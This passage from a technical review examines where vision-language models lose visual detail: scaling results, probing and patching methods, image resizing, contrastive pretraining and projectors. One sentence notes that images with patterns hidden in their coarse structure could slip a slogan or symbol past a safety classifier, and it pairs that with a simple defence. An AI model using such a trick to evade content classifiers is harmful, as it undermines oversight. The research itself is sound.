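However, they are concentrated in visual tasks. On the visual perception benchmark BLINK, the rate was 14.4%. One BLINK task shows a picture with a missing corner and asks which of two pieces fits. Qwen3-VL-4B got 84% of these right, and the 32B model got 62%. Saxena and colleagues also cite the Qwen team's report, where accuracy on a counting benchmark fell from 88.4% at 2B to 84.9% at 4B and 80.5% at 8B.

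Some of these differences do not reflect perception. When Saxena and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in the jigsaw task, the 4B model's lead over the 32B model shrank from 30 questions to 9, so part of the larger model's deficit came from the answer format. Chance also plays a role, since only 133 of the 375 cases would be statistically significant on their own, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

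The pattern still holds without the sparse models, which leaves 193 of the 375 cases. A difference in encoder size cannot explain 271 of the 375, because both models in those cases had encoders of the same size.

Saxena and colleagues then had both models in each case reason step by step. On MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge, only 7.6% of the main set of cases persisted, compared with 42.1% on BLINK and 48.6% on MME, which tests both perception and simple reasoning. This pattern would be expected if the persistent cases were mostly failures to extract something from the image, though they say they have not tested that directly.

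Gemma 3 helps answer this question because every size uses the same frozen encoder. If the 4B model reads a detail correctly without guessing and the 27B model gets it wrong, the detail was in the features both received, so the larger model's mistake must have arisen after the encoder. Saxena and colleagues found 26 cases of inverse scaling in this family, but many were in school science, including one on basic economic principles, so not all of them are examples of overlooked visual detail.

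A larger model from the same family will probably be better overall, but it may be worse at the particular skill a safety monitor needs, so that skill is worth retesting before switching models.

### A formula with a floor

Zhao and colleagues put backbone size and image detail into one formula, which they call the Separable Law:

L = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

The terms are:

- L is the error, meaning the share of questions that the model answers incorrectly.
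- N is the number of parameters in the language backbone.
- R is the number of visual tokens that enter the backbone.
- e∞ is the floor, the error that would remain with an unlimited backbone and unlimited visual tokens.
- A and B are constants that set how much error a small backbone and a shortage of visual tokens cause.
- α and β are constants that set how quickly those two errors shrink as N and R grow.

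If α is 0.5, making the backbone four times as large halves A/N^0.5, because the square root of 4 is 2. The third term does not contain N, so it stays the same.

Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong, with 10 percentage points from the floor, 20 from the backbone term and 10 from the visual-token term. Making the backbone four times larger lowers the total error to 30%, and another fourfold increase lowers it to 25%. A larger backbone alone cannot bring the error below 20%, because the floor and the visual-token term remain. Adding visual tokens can reduce it further, but not below the 10% floor.

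Zhao and colleagues fitted the formula to 26 InternVL and QwenVL models on four high-resolution image benchmarks, with image sizes from 224 pixels to 8K. It explained about 90% of the variation in error and fitted clearly better than a version that multiplies the two terms.

The median estimate of α differed widely between the two model families, at 0.59 for QwenVL and 0.19 for InternVL. Halving the backbone term would therefore take a backbone about 3 times as large for QwenVL and about 38 times as large for InternVL. Zhao and colleagues describe the two values of α as in agreement, but they are close only compared with the much larger difference in β.

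The paper also follows each question across all the backbone and image sizes in a model series. In 30.7% of these trajectories, average accuracy stayed below 0.20. Random guessing among four options would give 0.25, so the models probably made systematic errors on many of these questions. Between the quarter of configurations that used the least compute and the quarter that used the most, the probability the models gave to the correct answer rose by only 0.014 on average. It rose for some questions and fell for nearly as many others.

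Perception trajectories hit this ceiling less often than reasoning trajectories (26.5% versus 42.2%), which one would not expect if perception were the main obstacle to scaling. The fitted floors show the same pattern, with floors of 0.20 or higher in 20% of perception fits and 33% of reasoning fits.

The floor depended more on the type of skill than on the type of image. It was close to zero for most combinations that involved reading text or identifying objects, but 0.78 for reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that reading text benefits strongly from a larger model.

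However, the formula does not isolate perception. A wrong answer counts as an error whatever caused it, and a "reasoning" question about a high-resolution image also requires the model to find the right details. N leaves out the encoder, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that larger models in a series often have a different one. InternVL3-38B, for example, has a larger encoder than InternVL3-14B, and the formula counts anything that encoder contributed as an effect of the backbone.

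### What holds up

The claim that perception does not improve with a larger language model is too strong. The evidence for it is one test that small models nearly pass, another that most open models nearly fail, and a constant gap that may hide better descriptions. In Endo and Yeung-Levy's controlled experiment, a larger language model clearly helped, especially on the tasks that depended most on the image.

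That experiment stops at 8 billion parameters, while the studies that find little benefit reach 32, 78 or 110 billion. Both results could easily be right, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters may lack many basic visual skills that one with 8 billion has already learned, leaving less for one with 80 billion to add. The studies also test different tasks. Finding a described object and reading small print seem to benefit from a larger backbone, while fitting puzzle pieces together and comparing several images often do not.

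Very little controlled evidence exists at the sizes of current frontier models. The closest is the BLINK comparison by Lee and colleagues, which showed no steady improvement up to 743 billion parameters, but the models had different training set-ups. A better experiment would attach the same frozen encoder to language models from 8 billion to several hundred billion parameters, train them all the same way, and test them on small details that they cannot guess from the rest of the image.

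## How can one tell at which stage information was lost?

Anyone with access to a model's weights can find where a detail went missing. They can measure how easily a classifier can read a fact from the features at each stage, which shows what information is available there. They can also change something at one stage and see whether the answer changes, which shows what information the model uses.

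### A linear probe, step by step

The simplest probe is a *linear probe*, which only computes weighted sums of the features. Suppose the question is whether a man in a photograph is holding a phone or a small pistol. A researcher could test for this detail as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 scenes, each in two versions that differ only in the object in the man's hand.
2. Freeze the model so that its weights stay fixed, run all 2,000 images through it, and save the features at one stage, such as the encoder's output.
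3. Set aside a fifth of the scenes for testing, keeping both versions of each scene together. Otherwise, what the probe learns about one version could affect its guess about the other.
4. Train the probe on the remaining features and their correct labels, then test it on the scenes it has not seen.
5. Repeat this with each fifth of the scenes as the test set, and average the results.
6. Do the same with randomly shuffled labels. There is now nothing to learn, so the score shows how well the probe does by chance.
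7. Move on to the next stage of the model and start again from step 2.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) splits its data this way, keeping the original and altered versions of each image together.

For a feature vector h, the probe's answer is

ŷ = the answer y with the highest value of w_y · h + b_y,

where w_y is a list of weights for answer y and b_y is a constant. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained such probes at every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder and backbone, using drawings of coloured shapes joined by arrows. The model itself got the direction of an arrow right only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, but probes could read the direction from its internal features.

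Their standard for success was low, however. They counted any accuracy above chance, and they scored each layer of the encoder by its best position in the image. With hundreds of positions, some will beat chance by luck. A better baseline would be the accuracy that a probe trained on shuffled labels reaches at its best position.

Shuffling the labels also shows when chance accuracy is higher than one would assume. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the labels for questions with two possible answers, and its probes still scored 55% to 63%, probably because one answer was more common than the other.

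Probes can also learn shortcuts. At some positions, the first probes that Yoshida and colleagues trained were almost perfect at identifying a target shape's colour, because they reported whatever colour was present, regardless of which shape had it. Adding drawings without the target shape, labelled "not there", fixed this.

### Three invented models

Suppose that three models all do little better than chance on the phone-or-pistol question, and that probes with shuffled labels score about 50% at every stage.

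| | Probe on encoder output | Probe on projector output | Probe on last backbone layer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 53% | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Model B | 92% | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Model C | 93% | 91% | 90% | 58% |

In Model A, the problem starts in the encoder or earlier, perhaps when the model shrinks the image. In Model B, the encoder captures the object, but the projector either discards that information or rearranges it so that a linear probe can no longer detect it. In Model C, the information is still easy to read at the last layer but barely affects the answer.

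The *encoder-output gap* is the difference between a probe's score on the encoder's output and the whole model's score. It is 36 points for Model B and 35 for Model C, so distinguishing their failures also requires the probes between the encoder and the model's answer.

### When a low score misleads

Model A's encoder may have captured the pistol even though the probe could not find it. A common reason for such misses is pooling, in which researchers average the features of all patches into a single vector before training a probe. This works for the overall scene, but if the pistol affects only one of 266 vectors, averaging shrinks its signal by a factor of 266.

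An *attentive probe* learns which patches matter. It computes a weighted average

z = Σ a_t h_t,

where h_t is the feature vector of patch t and the weights a_t add up to 1. Plain averaging gives every patch the same weight. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on the same frozen encoders. Averaging made some information look absent, and a probe with learned weights recovered most of it without any training on where to look.

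The information may also be in a form that no weighted sum can detect. If two features are either both high or both low for the pistol, but one is high and the other low for the phone, a linear probe on them will fail. A *nonlinear probe*, a small neural network, can learn the difference. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) used a small network that preserves the arrangement of the patches to read a grid's layout from the encoder's features, and compared the result with the model's written answer.

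Information can seem to disappear at one stage and come back at a later one. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), linear probes could recover a patch's position from early encoder layers but hardly from the last ones. They could recover it again inside the backbone, most clearly around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B. By the data-processing inequality, the backbone cannot have recreated absent information, so the probes must have missed position information that was still present in the last encoder layers.

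The paper suggests that the projector's output still marks the four corners of the image, which lets the backbone infer where each row of patches ends. The order of the visual tokens also carries information about position, which a probe cannot use if it is given one token at a time.

Finally, the probe may have had too few training examples. If its accuracy is still rising as the training set grows, the final score understates the accuracy that the features allow.

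### When a high score misleads

A flexible probe can learn the task itself, so its score may show little about how the features represent the answer. In the extreme case, a large enough probe could learn to detect pistols from raw pixels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their probes identified parts of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only succeed by memorising the labels. (With ordinary shuffled labels, memorising does not help on new examples.) They then defined

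selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one was much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about the features.

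A control task may not measure the probe alone, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probes. This check relies on the assumption that features cannot contain information about random labels. But each label depends only on the word, so features that make the word easy to identify also make the control task easier. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite.

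Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

Comparing stages is also difficult because the features change size. In the Qwen2.5-VL set-up that Li and colleagues studied in *Lost in Embeddings*, the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,280 numbers for each image, and the projector turns them into 144 vectors of 3,584 numbers. A linear probe on a projector vector has nearly three times as many weights as one on an encoder vector, so it can memorise more. Liao and colleagues compressed their probes' features to the 50 dimensions that varied most. This makes the sizes equal, but a small pistol in the image may not affect those dimensions much.

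Comparing the encoder with the output can also be unfair to the model, because the probe has trained on hundreds of phone-or-pistol images and the model answers without that training. Some of the encoder-output gap may disappear if the backbone trains on the same examples.

### Comparing all the features at once

A probe tests one fact at a time. Other methods compare features before and after a stage without any labels. Li and colleagues found the k images most similar to a given image before the projector, did the same after it, and calculated how many appeared in both lists:

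overlap = (number of images in both lists) / k

If k is 3 and two images appear in both lists, the overlap is 0.67.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers and networks. Let X hold the features at one stage, with one row per image, and let Y hold the features of the same images at another stage. After subtracting the average from every column, the linear version is

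CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two stages arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. A value of 0 means that their features are uncorrelated. X and Y can have different numbers of columns, which is convenient for comparing an encoder with a projector.

CKA can miss the loss of details that matter for safety. Suppose the features are two independent numbers. The first encodes the type of place and has a variance of 100, and the second encodes whether an object is a phone or a pistol and has a variance of 1. If the projector deletes the second number, it removes all information about the pistol, but CKA is still 0.99995. If the projector instead multiplies the second number by 100, it loses no information, but CKA falls to 0.02.

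Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*, likewise showed that CKA can change a lot while a network behaves much the same. Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness. In tests by Li and colleagues, one projector reordered most neighbours but made similar images easier to retrieve.

Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's features from the projector's output and measured the squared error for each patch. An accurate reconstruction shows that the projector kept the information, even if it rearranged it, but a poor one means that either the projector discarded something or the reconstruction network was too weak.

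To reduce the chance that a network was too weak, they used networks larger than the projectors, with 843 million parameters compared with 45 million for Qwen2.5-VL's projector. The average error can still be low when a small detail is lost.

### Changing the model and watching the answer

None of these measurements show whether the model uses the information, so researchers also intervene in the model, for example by swapping some of its parts. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that often overlooked edits to images, such as a third leg added to an ostrich. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. Copying only the fine-tuned middle layers into the original model raised it to 24.3%, and copying the final 14 to 20 layers gave the largest gains. This suggests that the failure arises in the middle and late backbone,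 although layers from two versions of a model may not work well together.

Another way is *ablation*, which removes or blocks part of the model's internal information. Yoshida and colleagues took the positions where their probes did well and replaced the features there with an average vector. As a control, they did the same at random positions. In a late encoder layer, accuracy on questions about a shape fell by 55.7 points more than in the control, so the model relied on information at those positions. Near the end of the backbone, the replacement made no difference, presumably because the information had already moved elsewhere.

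*Causal patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. For the phone-or-pistol question, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the phone image and note the probability of the answer "pistol", say 0.05.
2. Run it on the pistol image with the same question. The probability is now 0.85.
3. Run it on the phone image again, but at one layer replace the activations of the visual tokens with those from the pistol run.
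4. Let the model finish, and note the new probability of "pistol", say 0.65.

The *restoration score* is the share of the original difference that the copied activations bring back:

(0.65 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.75.

The visual tokens at that layer therefore carry much of the information the answer depends on. Repeating the test with other layers, or with the words of the question, shows the path the information takes.

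*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) showed why ablation alone can mislead. When Qwen3-VL-4B named an object in response to an open question, patching the text activations had no effect at any layer, so the answer came directly from the visual tokens. But blocking this direct route did not reduce accuracy, because the model could get the same information through the words of the question. Ablation can therefore miss a route that a model normally uses but does not need, whereas patching can detect it.

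Salazar and colleagues patched only pairs of images that the model had answered correctly. Their results describe how information flows when the model succeeds, and it may flow differently when the model fails.

### Changing the image

Outsiders can only change the input to a closed model, as *DISSECT* does with its five modes. The simplest test is to remove the image. Liao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, first with the photograph and then with a blank grey image of the same size. All values are percentages, and guessing gives 50%.

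| Question | Probe | Model with photograph | Model with grey blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The model clearly used the photograph to tell left from right. The probe did best on above and below, but the model answered those questions just as well without the photograph. On front and behind, the photograph made the model do worse than chance, which suggests that the model interpreted a real visual cue backwards. Replacing the photograph with an unrelated one led to the same conclusions as replacing it with a grey blank.

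Amplifying the internal signal for above and below raised accuracy from 59% to 79%, but the gain was almost as large with a blank grey image (19 points, compared with 21). This suggests that most of the gain did not come from recovering unused visual knowledge.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the 94.1% probe score reflects a tendency to answer "above" rather than vision. That cannot be the whole explanation, because "below" was correct 69% of the time, so giving the same answer every time would score at most 69%. The probe must have picked up something about the individual questions, either from the photographs or the wording. Training the same probe on runs with blank images would help show which.

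A researcher can test a single detail by blurring or removing only the region that contains it. But *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the visual tokens that strongly influence the answer often lie outside the object in question. The encoder mixes information between patches, so removing the pistol's tokens may leave traces of it in other tokens. Blurring the pixels before they reach the encoder avoids this, but the blur itself may cause errors.

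Replacing the pistol with a phone is a cleaner test. Some tests of multimodal judges use similar edits to see whether the score changes. The matched pairs used for the probes already allow this test. If Model C gives the same answer for both versions of a scene, but a probe on its last layer tells them apart, the information reaches that layer without affecting the answer.

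## What is lost in resizing and in the image encoder?

Some older encoders shrink photographs even further than Gemma 4 does. One is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and many open models have used since. Its largest version has a fixed input of 336 by 336 pixels, so a photograph 4,000 pixels wide has to shrink by a factor of 11.9 to fit. A pistol that measured 60 by 40 pixels then measures about 5 by 3.4, and covers about 17 of the 196 pixels in one 14-by-14 patch.

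Each pixel of the small image is the average of roughly 142 original pixels. The small image may still show that a man is holding something dark, but the object's 17 pixels could look nearly the same if it were a phone. If two photographs shrink to exactly the same small image, that image contains no information about how they differed.

A 4,000 by 3,000 photograph also doesn't fit a square input. A system can crop 500 pixels from both the left and the right, which removes a quarter of the picture. It can also squash the picture, which distorts the shapes in it, or add blank bars, which take up a quarter of the patches.

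*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) shows what more pixels are worth. It compared versions of Google's SigLIP encoder in the same kind of multimodal model:

| Encoder parameters | Input width | Text in photographs | Finding a described object | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 million | 224 pixels | 31.5 | 63.9 | 72.5 |
| 428 million | 224 pixels | 42.1 | 63.3 | 75.9 |
| 93 million | 384 pixels | 44.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 |

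The larger encoder was better at reading but no better at finding objects, while higher resolution improved both. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, increasing a very large SigLIP 2 encoder's input from 256 to 384 pixels raised its score on documents from 15.9 to 24.6 but left its score on general questions at 68.1. An average over many kinds of question can therefore hide most of the damage from resizing.

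### Tiles, native shapes and fewer tokens

*Tiling* cuts the photograph into squares of the encoder's input size and encodes each one separately, usually along with a small copy of the whole picture. At full size, the 4,000 by 3,000 photograph would need 108 tiles and, at 576 patches per tile, 62,208 visual tokens, so developers cap the number of tiles. With a cap of 12, the photograph shrinks to 1,344 by 1,008 and the pistol is 20 pixels long. Tiling keeps more local detail, but if a tile border runs through the pistol, the encoder processes the two halves separately and the backbone has to combine them.

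*Native resolution* means that the encoder accepts images of different shapes and sizes, but large images are usually still shrunk to fit a token limit. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called NaFlex that nearly preserves the proportions of each image and uses at most 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. NaFlex would shrink the example photograph to 576 by 432 pixels, leaving the pistol about 9 pixels long.

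A fixed token budget seems to hurt performance on large images. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao et al., 2026) compared several models after giving them the same kind of additional training. Gemma-3-12B, which represents every image as a single tile with 256 tokens, scored 36.1 on a test with 4K images, compared with 60.0 for InternVL3-8B and 68.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On a test that depends less on resolution, it trailed the other two by only 7 to 13 points. The models also differ in their encoders and backbones, so the token budget may not explain the whole gap.

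Resizing does not always lead to a poor score. On HumanSightBench, Qwen 3.8-Max scored 63.9% with resized images, less than two points behind GPT-6 Astra, which received the images at their original resolution. Su and colleagues caution that resizing may affect fine detail and that their results do not isolate its effect.

Developers can also reduce the number of tokens after encoding. *Merging* combines several tokens into one, which can dilute a small detail just as pooling does for a probe. *Pruning* deletes the tokens that some rule scores as unimportant and leaves the others unchanged. If the rule ignores the question, it may delete the tokens the answer depends on, such as those for a dark spot in the corner. Deleting even a few tokens can remove most of the information about an object, because that information is often concentrated in a few of its patches. The visual-token term in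 the Separable Law captures the average effect of having fewer tokens, but not which details are lost.

### When a smaller image reveals more

Shrinking an image can also help. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) generated 112 images, each with a word or an object hidden in its large-scale pattern of light and dark. For example, the buildings and shadows of a city street may form the words "New York". People can find the hidden content by squinting or stepping back.

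Eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the hidden text or object in 0% to 5.4% of the full-size images. Telling them what was hidden and asking whether it was there raised this to 10.7% at most. Instructions to zoom out made almost no difference. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised the same models' scores to between 91% and 100%.

The small image contains only information from the large one, so the hidden word was already in the full-size pixels. The experiment does not show whether the encoder dropped the word or the backbone failed to use it.

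*SemVink* attributes the failure to redundancy, because the large images produced about 1,000 nearly identical tokens and the small ones about 10. Redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5, one of the eleven models, resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels and always uses 576 tokens. For this model, shrinking an image first only blurs it, which removes the fine texture of leaves and windows and lets the coarse pattern dominate.

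These images are synthetic and the models are from 2025 or earlier, but somebody could use the same trick to hide a slogan or a symbol from a safety classifier. Checking a thumbnail as well as the full image would take very little extra compute.

### What contrastive pretraining rewards

Even when a detail survives resizing, the encoder may not have learned to represent it. In contrastive pretraining, the encoder turns each image i in a batch of N into a vector u_i, and a text encoder turns each caption j into a vector v_j. Both have length 1. The loss for the images is

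L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [exp(u_i · v_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i · v_j / τ)].

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the image's own caption out of all the captions in the batch, and τ controls how sharply that probability depends on similarity. CLIP averages this loss with a second one, which uses the probability of each caption's own image out of all the images in the batch.

Suppose a batch consists of two photographs that differ only in whether a man is holding a phone or a pistol, and both captions read "a man at a bus stop". The captions have the same vector, so the fraction is ½ and the first loss is log 2, or 0.69, whatever the encoder does. The second loss is lowest when the caption fits both photographs equally well. Representing the pistol therefore does not lower the loss, and raises it if it changes how well the photograph fits the caption.

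An encoder that distinguishes a phone from a pistol can bring both losses close to zero when the captions are "a man holding a phone" and "a man holding a pistol". What the encoder learns therefore depends heavily on what people write about their pictures, and captions often leave out which way a dog is facing or how many windows a house has.

SigLIP classifies every image-caption pair separately as matching or not, instead of choosing among captions. If the two photographs have identical captions, training still doesn't reward the encoder for telling them apart.

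The image encoder can preserve details that its training doesn't reward. The training loss depends on one summary vector per image, but multimodal models usually take the separate patch vectors, which may contain details the summary vector lacks. Edges and shapes that help the encoder recognise a man may also be enough to recognise what he is holding.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) made the best-known case that CLIP's blind spots carry over to multimodal models. It searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP represents as nearly the same but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, represents as clearly different. Each pair had to have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

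The researchers looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets a point only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 38.7%, and most other models scored below 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their errors were independent.

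GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relations
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

The researchers then tested encoders of the CLIP type directly, by having them match 15 pairs of images per pattern to short descriptions. These are the average scores with 224-pixel images, where the parameter counts include the text encoder:

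| Encoder | Parameters | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (L) | 0.4 billion | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP (L) | 0.4 billion | 23.7% |
| SigLIP | 0.9 billion | 37.8% |
| MetaCLIP (H) | 1.0 billion | 25.2% |
| DFN | 1.0 billion | 39.3% |
| EVA-01 | 1.1 billion | 23.0% |
| EVA-02 | 5.0 billion | 33.3% |

*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger encoders and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. Training method seems to matter more than size, since SigLIP and DFN both did better than an encoder five times as large. However, results for individual patterns are very noisy because, as *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out, one pair changes the score by 6.67 points.

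Higher resolution did not help either. OpenAI's CLIP scored 20.0% with 336-pixel images, and SigLIP and DFN did slightly worse with larger images. This makes sense if the dog fills half the picture, because the direction it faces is visible even in a thumbnail. Resizing and contrastive pretraining therefore tend to remove different information, and higher resolution only helps with information lost in resizing.

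The multimodal models tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP. Across the nine patterns, the correlation with CLIP was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and 0.31 for GPT-4V. This fits with the encoder causing the errors, but some patterns may be hard for every model.

The researchers chose these pairs because CLIP confuses them, so the scores do not show how often CLIP fails on ordinary photographs. A similarity of 0.95 also leaves an angle of about 18 degrees between the two vectors, which may be enough for a backbone that has learned the direction in which they differ.

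Scores on MMVP are now much higher. Xiao and colleagues report a "task accuracy" of 80.0% for Qwen3-VL-235B without additional training and 81.9% with it. If this metric scores questions individually instead of in pairs, guessing would score 50%, and the improvement since 2024 would be smaller than it looks. The newest models are still weak at counting, one of MMVP's nine patterns, on HumanSightBench.

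### The same features, read differently

If CLIP's features lacked the details in question, no model that uses them could answer correctly without guessing. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested this with multimodal models that contain the original CLIP encoder with its weights frozen. CLIP itself had to match images to captions by comparing vectors, and the multimodal models had to say whether each caption fitted. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each got right:

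| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaMA-3-V-8B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1.9 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 25 |
| On or under | 23.3 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 25 |
| MMVP, as caption matching | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 25 |

CLIP scored below chance at telling left from right because it tended to prefer the same caption for both images in a pair, which gets one right and one wrong. Its features still contained the information, since LLaVA-1.5 used them to get almost every pair right.

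Most of the information about left and right was in CLIP's patch vectors. When Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only CLIP's summary vector, its score on telling left from right fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data did not help, even with captions that differed only in the words "left" and "right".

Tests that compare summary vectors can also be misleading, because an unusual camera angle can change the vector more than a moved chair does. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested whether encoders could identify which of four views of a scene contradicted the other three, taking the view whose vector was least similar to the rest as the encoder's answer. The CLIP encoders were right 19% to 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Ordinary vision transformers did about as badly, so contrastive pretraining is probably not the cause.

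### Can the backbone repair poor features?

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the encoder. They tested three models with the same CLIP encoder (LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and BakLLaVA with 7 billion) to see whether the visual tokens for part of an animal or person, such as a cat's ear, could be linked to the right word.

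For this they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step, choosing an output word, to the activations of a visual token in an earlier layer. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The score for a part is

1 − log(rank of the correct word) / log(vocabulary size),

using the patch where the word ranks highest. With 32,000 words, first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.78. The undamaged models averaged about 0.8 or more.

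The researchers then blocked *self-attention*, the mechanism by which patches exchange information, between the part and the rest of the image:

- With the block only in the backbone, scores fell slightly. The encoder's features were therefore mostly ready to read.
- With the block in both the encoder and the backbone, scores collapsed.
- With the block only in the encoder, scores recovered most of the way to normal as the tokens passed through the backbone.

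The 13-billion-parameter model recovered more than the smaller ones. It recovered fully when the block covered only the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers, though it needed more of its own layers to do so. This is some of the most direct evidence that a larger language model can make up for a weaker encoder, but it comes from a few models in one family of designs.

Recovery was incomplete when more layers were blocked. Blocking layers 7 to 24 did about as much damage as blocking all 24, which suggests that the middle layers extract something the backbone cannot rebuild. Takishita and colleagues conclude from their results that the first six layers do this, but leaving those layers intact hardly helped.

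None of this contradicts the data-processing inequality. The block stopped the ear's patches from exchanging information with the patches showing the rest of the cat, but all the patches still reached the backbone. The backbone could combine them itself, which made the inaccessible information accessible.

The task is also easy in ways that matter for safety. Each of the 567 images shows an animal or a person that fills at least a fifth of the picture, with no others of the same kind, and the researchers supplied the location of each part. Parts are easy to predict from context, since a pointed shape on top of a cat's head is almost certainly an ear. The researchers excluded images in which a model named the animal even after they had masked it, but a model could still guess the part when the animal was visible.

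A man's hand and coat do not reveal whether he is holding a phone or a pistol, so the backbone would have much less evidence to use in that case. The task does not cover counting, direction, small print or small objects in a crowd. It also does not test whether the information affects the model's answer.

### What newer encoders change

For the older CLIP encoders, the details most clearly missing are those that resizing averages away, such as small print and the shape of a distant object. Information about left and right, and about the parts of a large animal, is present in the patch vectors but hard to read from the summary vector.

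For many of the MMVP patterns, it is unclear whether the encoder lost the relevant details. LLaMA-3-V got half the pairs right from frozen CLIP features. If it could answer some pairs reliably and guessed on the rest, with a 25% chance of getting each guessed pair right, it could answer about a third of them reliably, because ⅓ + ⅔ × 25% = 50%. The details needed for the other two thirds may be absent from the features, or a better backbone might still find them.

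Newer encoders are trained on tasks that reward more kinds of detail. Tschannen and colleagues kept SigLIP's loss in SigLIP 2 and added several training tasks. In one, a small text decoder has to write captions, locate the region a phrase describes, and describe a given region. Near the end of training, the encoder also has to match the features of a whole image when given only part of it, and predict the features of hidden patches. If half of a pistol is hidden, the visible half helps to predict the rest, so the encoder can lower its loss by representing the pistol even when no caption mentions it.

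Captions still matter a lot, but SigLIP 2 uses only the first 64 tokens of each. *Long Story Short* (2025) found that learning from long captions helps models learn how objects relate to each other, and vice versa, which suggests that fuller captions would help.

Another approach drops the matching task and trains the encoder only by generating captions, so every word of the caption affects training, but details that no caption mentions still do not. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) compared frozen encoders attached to the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model. OpenVision 2, which was trained this way, averaged 58.7, compared with 56.9 for SigLIP and 53.1 for CLIP. Its lead over CLIP was largest on reading text and writing captions. OpenVision 2 and CLIP both scored 47.8 on SEED-2, a test with general questions.

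In natively trained models, the encoder learns together with the backbone, so it is trained to preserve details that training questions depend on. That should help with direction and counting if the training data contain enough questions about them, but so far the comparison by Brown and colleagues shows no clear advantage for joint training. Natively trained models also still resize large images to fit a token limit.

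## Does the projector discard information or only rearrange it?

How much information a projector discards depends on its design. A projector that handles each patch separately mostly rearranges the encoder's features. One that compresses hundreds of patches into a few dozen visual tokens will usually also discard some detail.

### The main designs

The simplest projector is a *linear layer*, which multiplies each patch's feature vector f by a matrix of learned weights, x = Wf. A small *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) uses two matrices with a nonlinear function φ between them:

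x = W₂ φ(W₁ f)

Linear and MLP projectors both turn each patch into one visual token, and the choice between them matters little. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), switching from a linear layer to a two-layer MLP raised the average score from 77.2 to 78.1.

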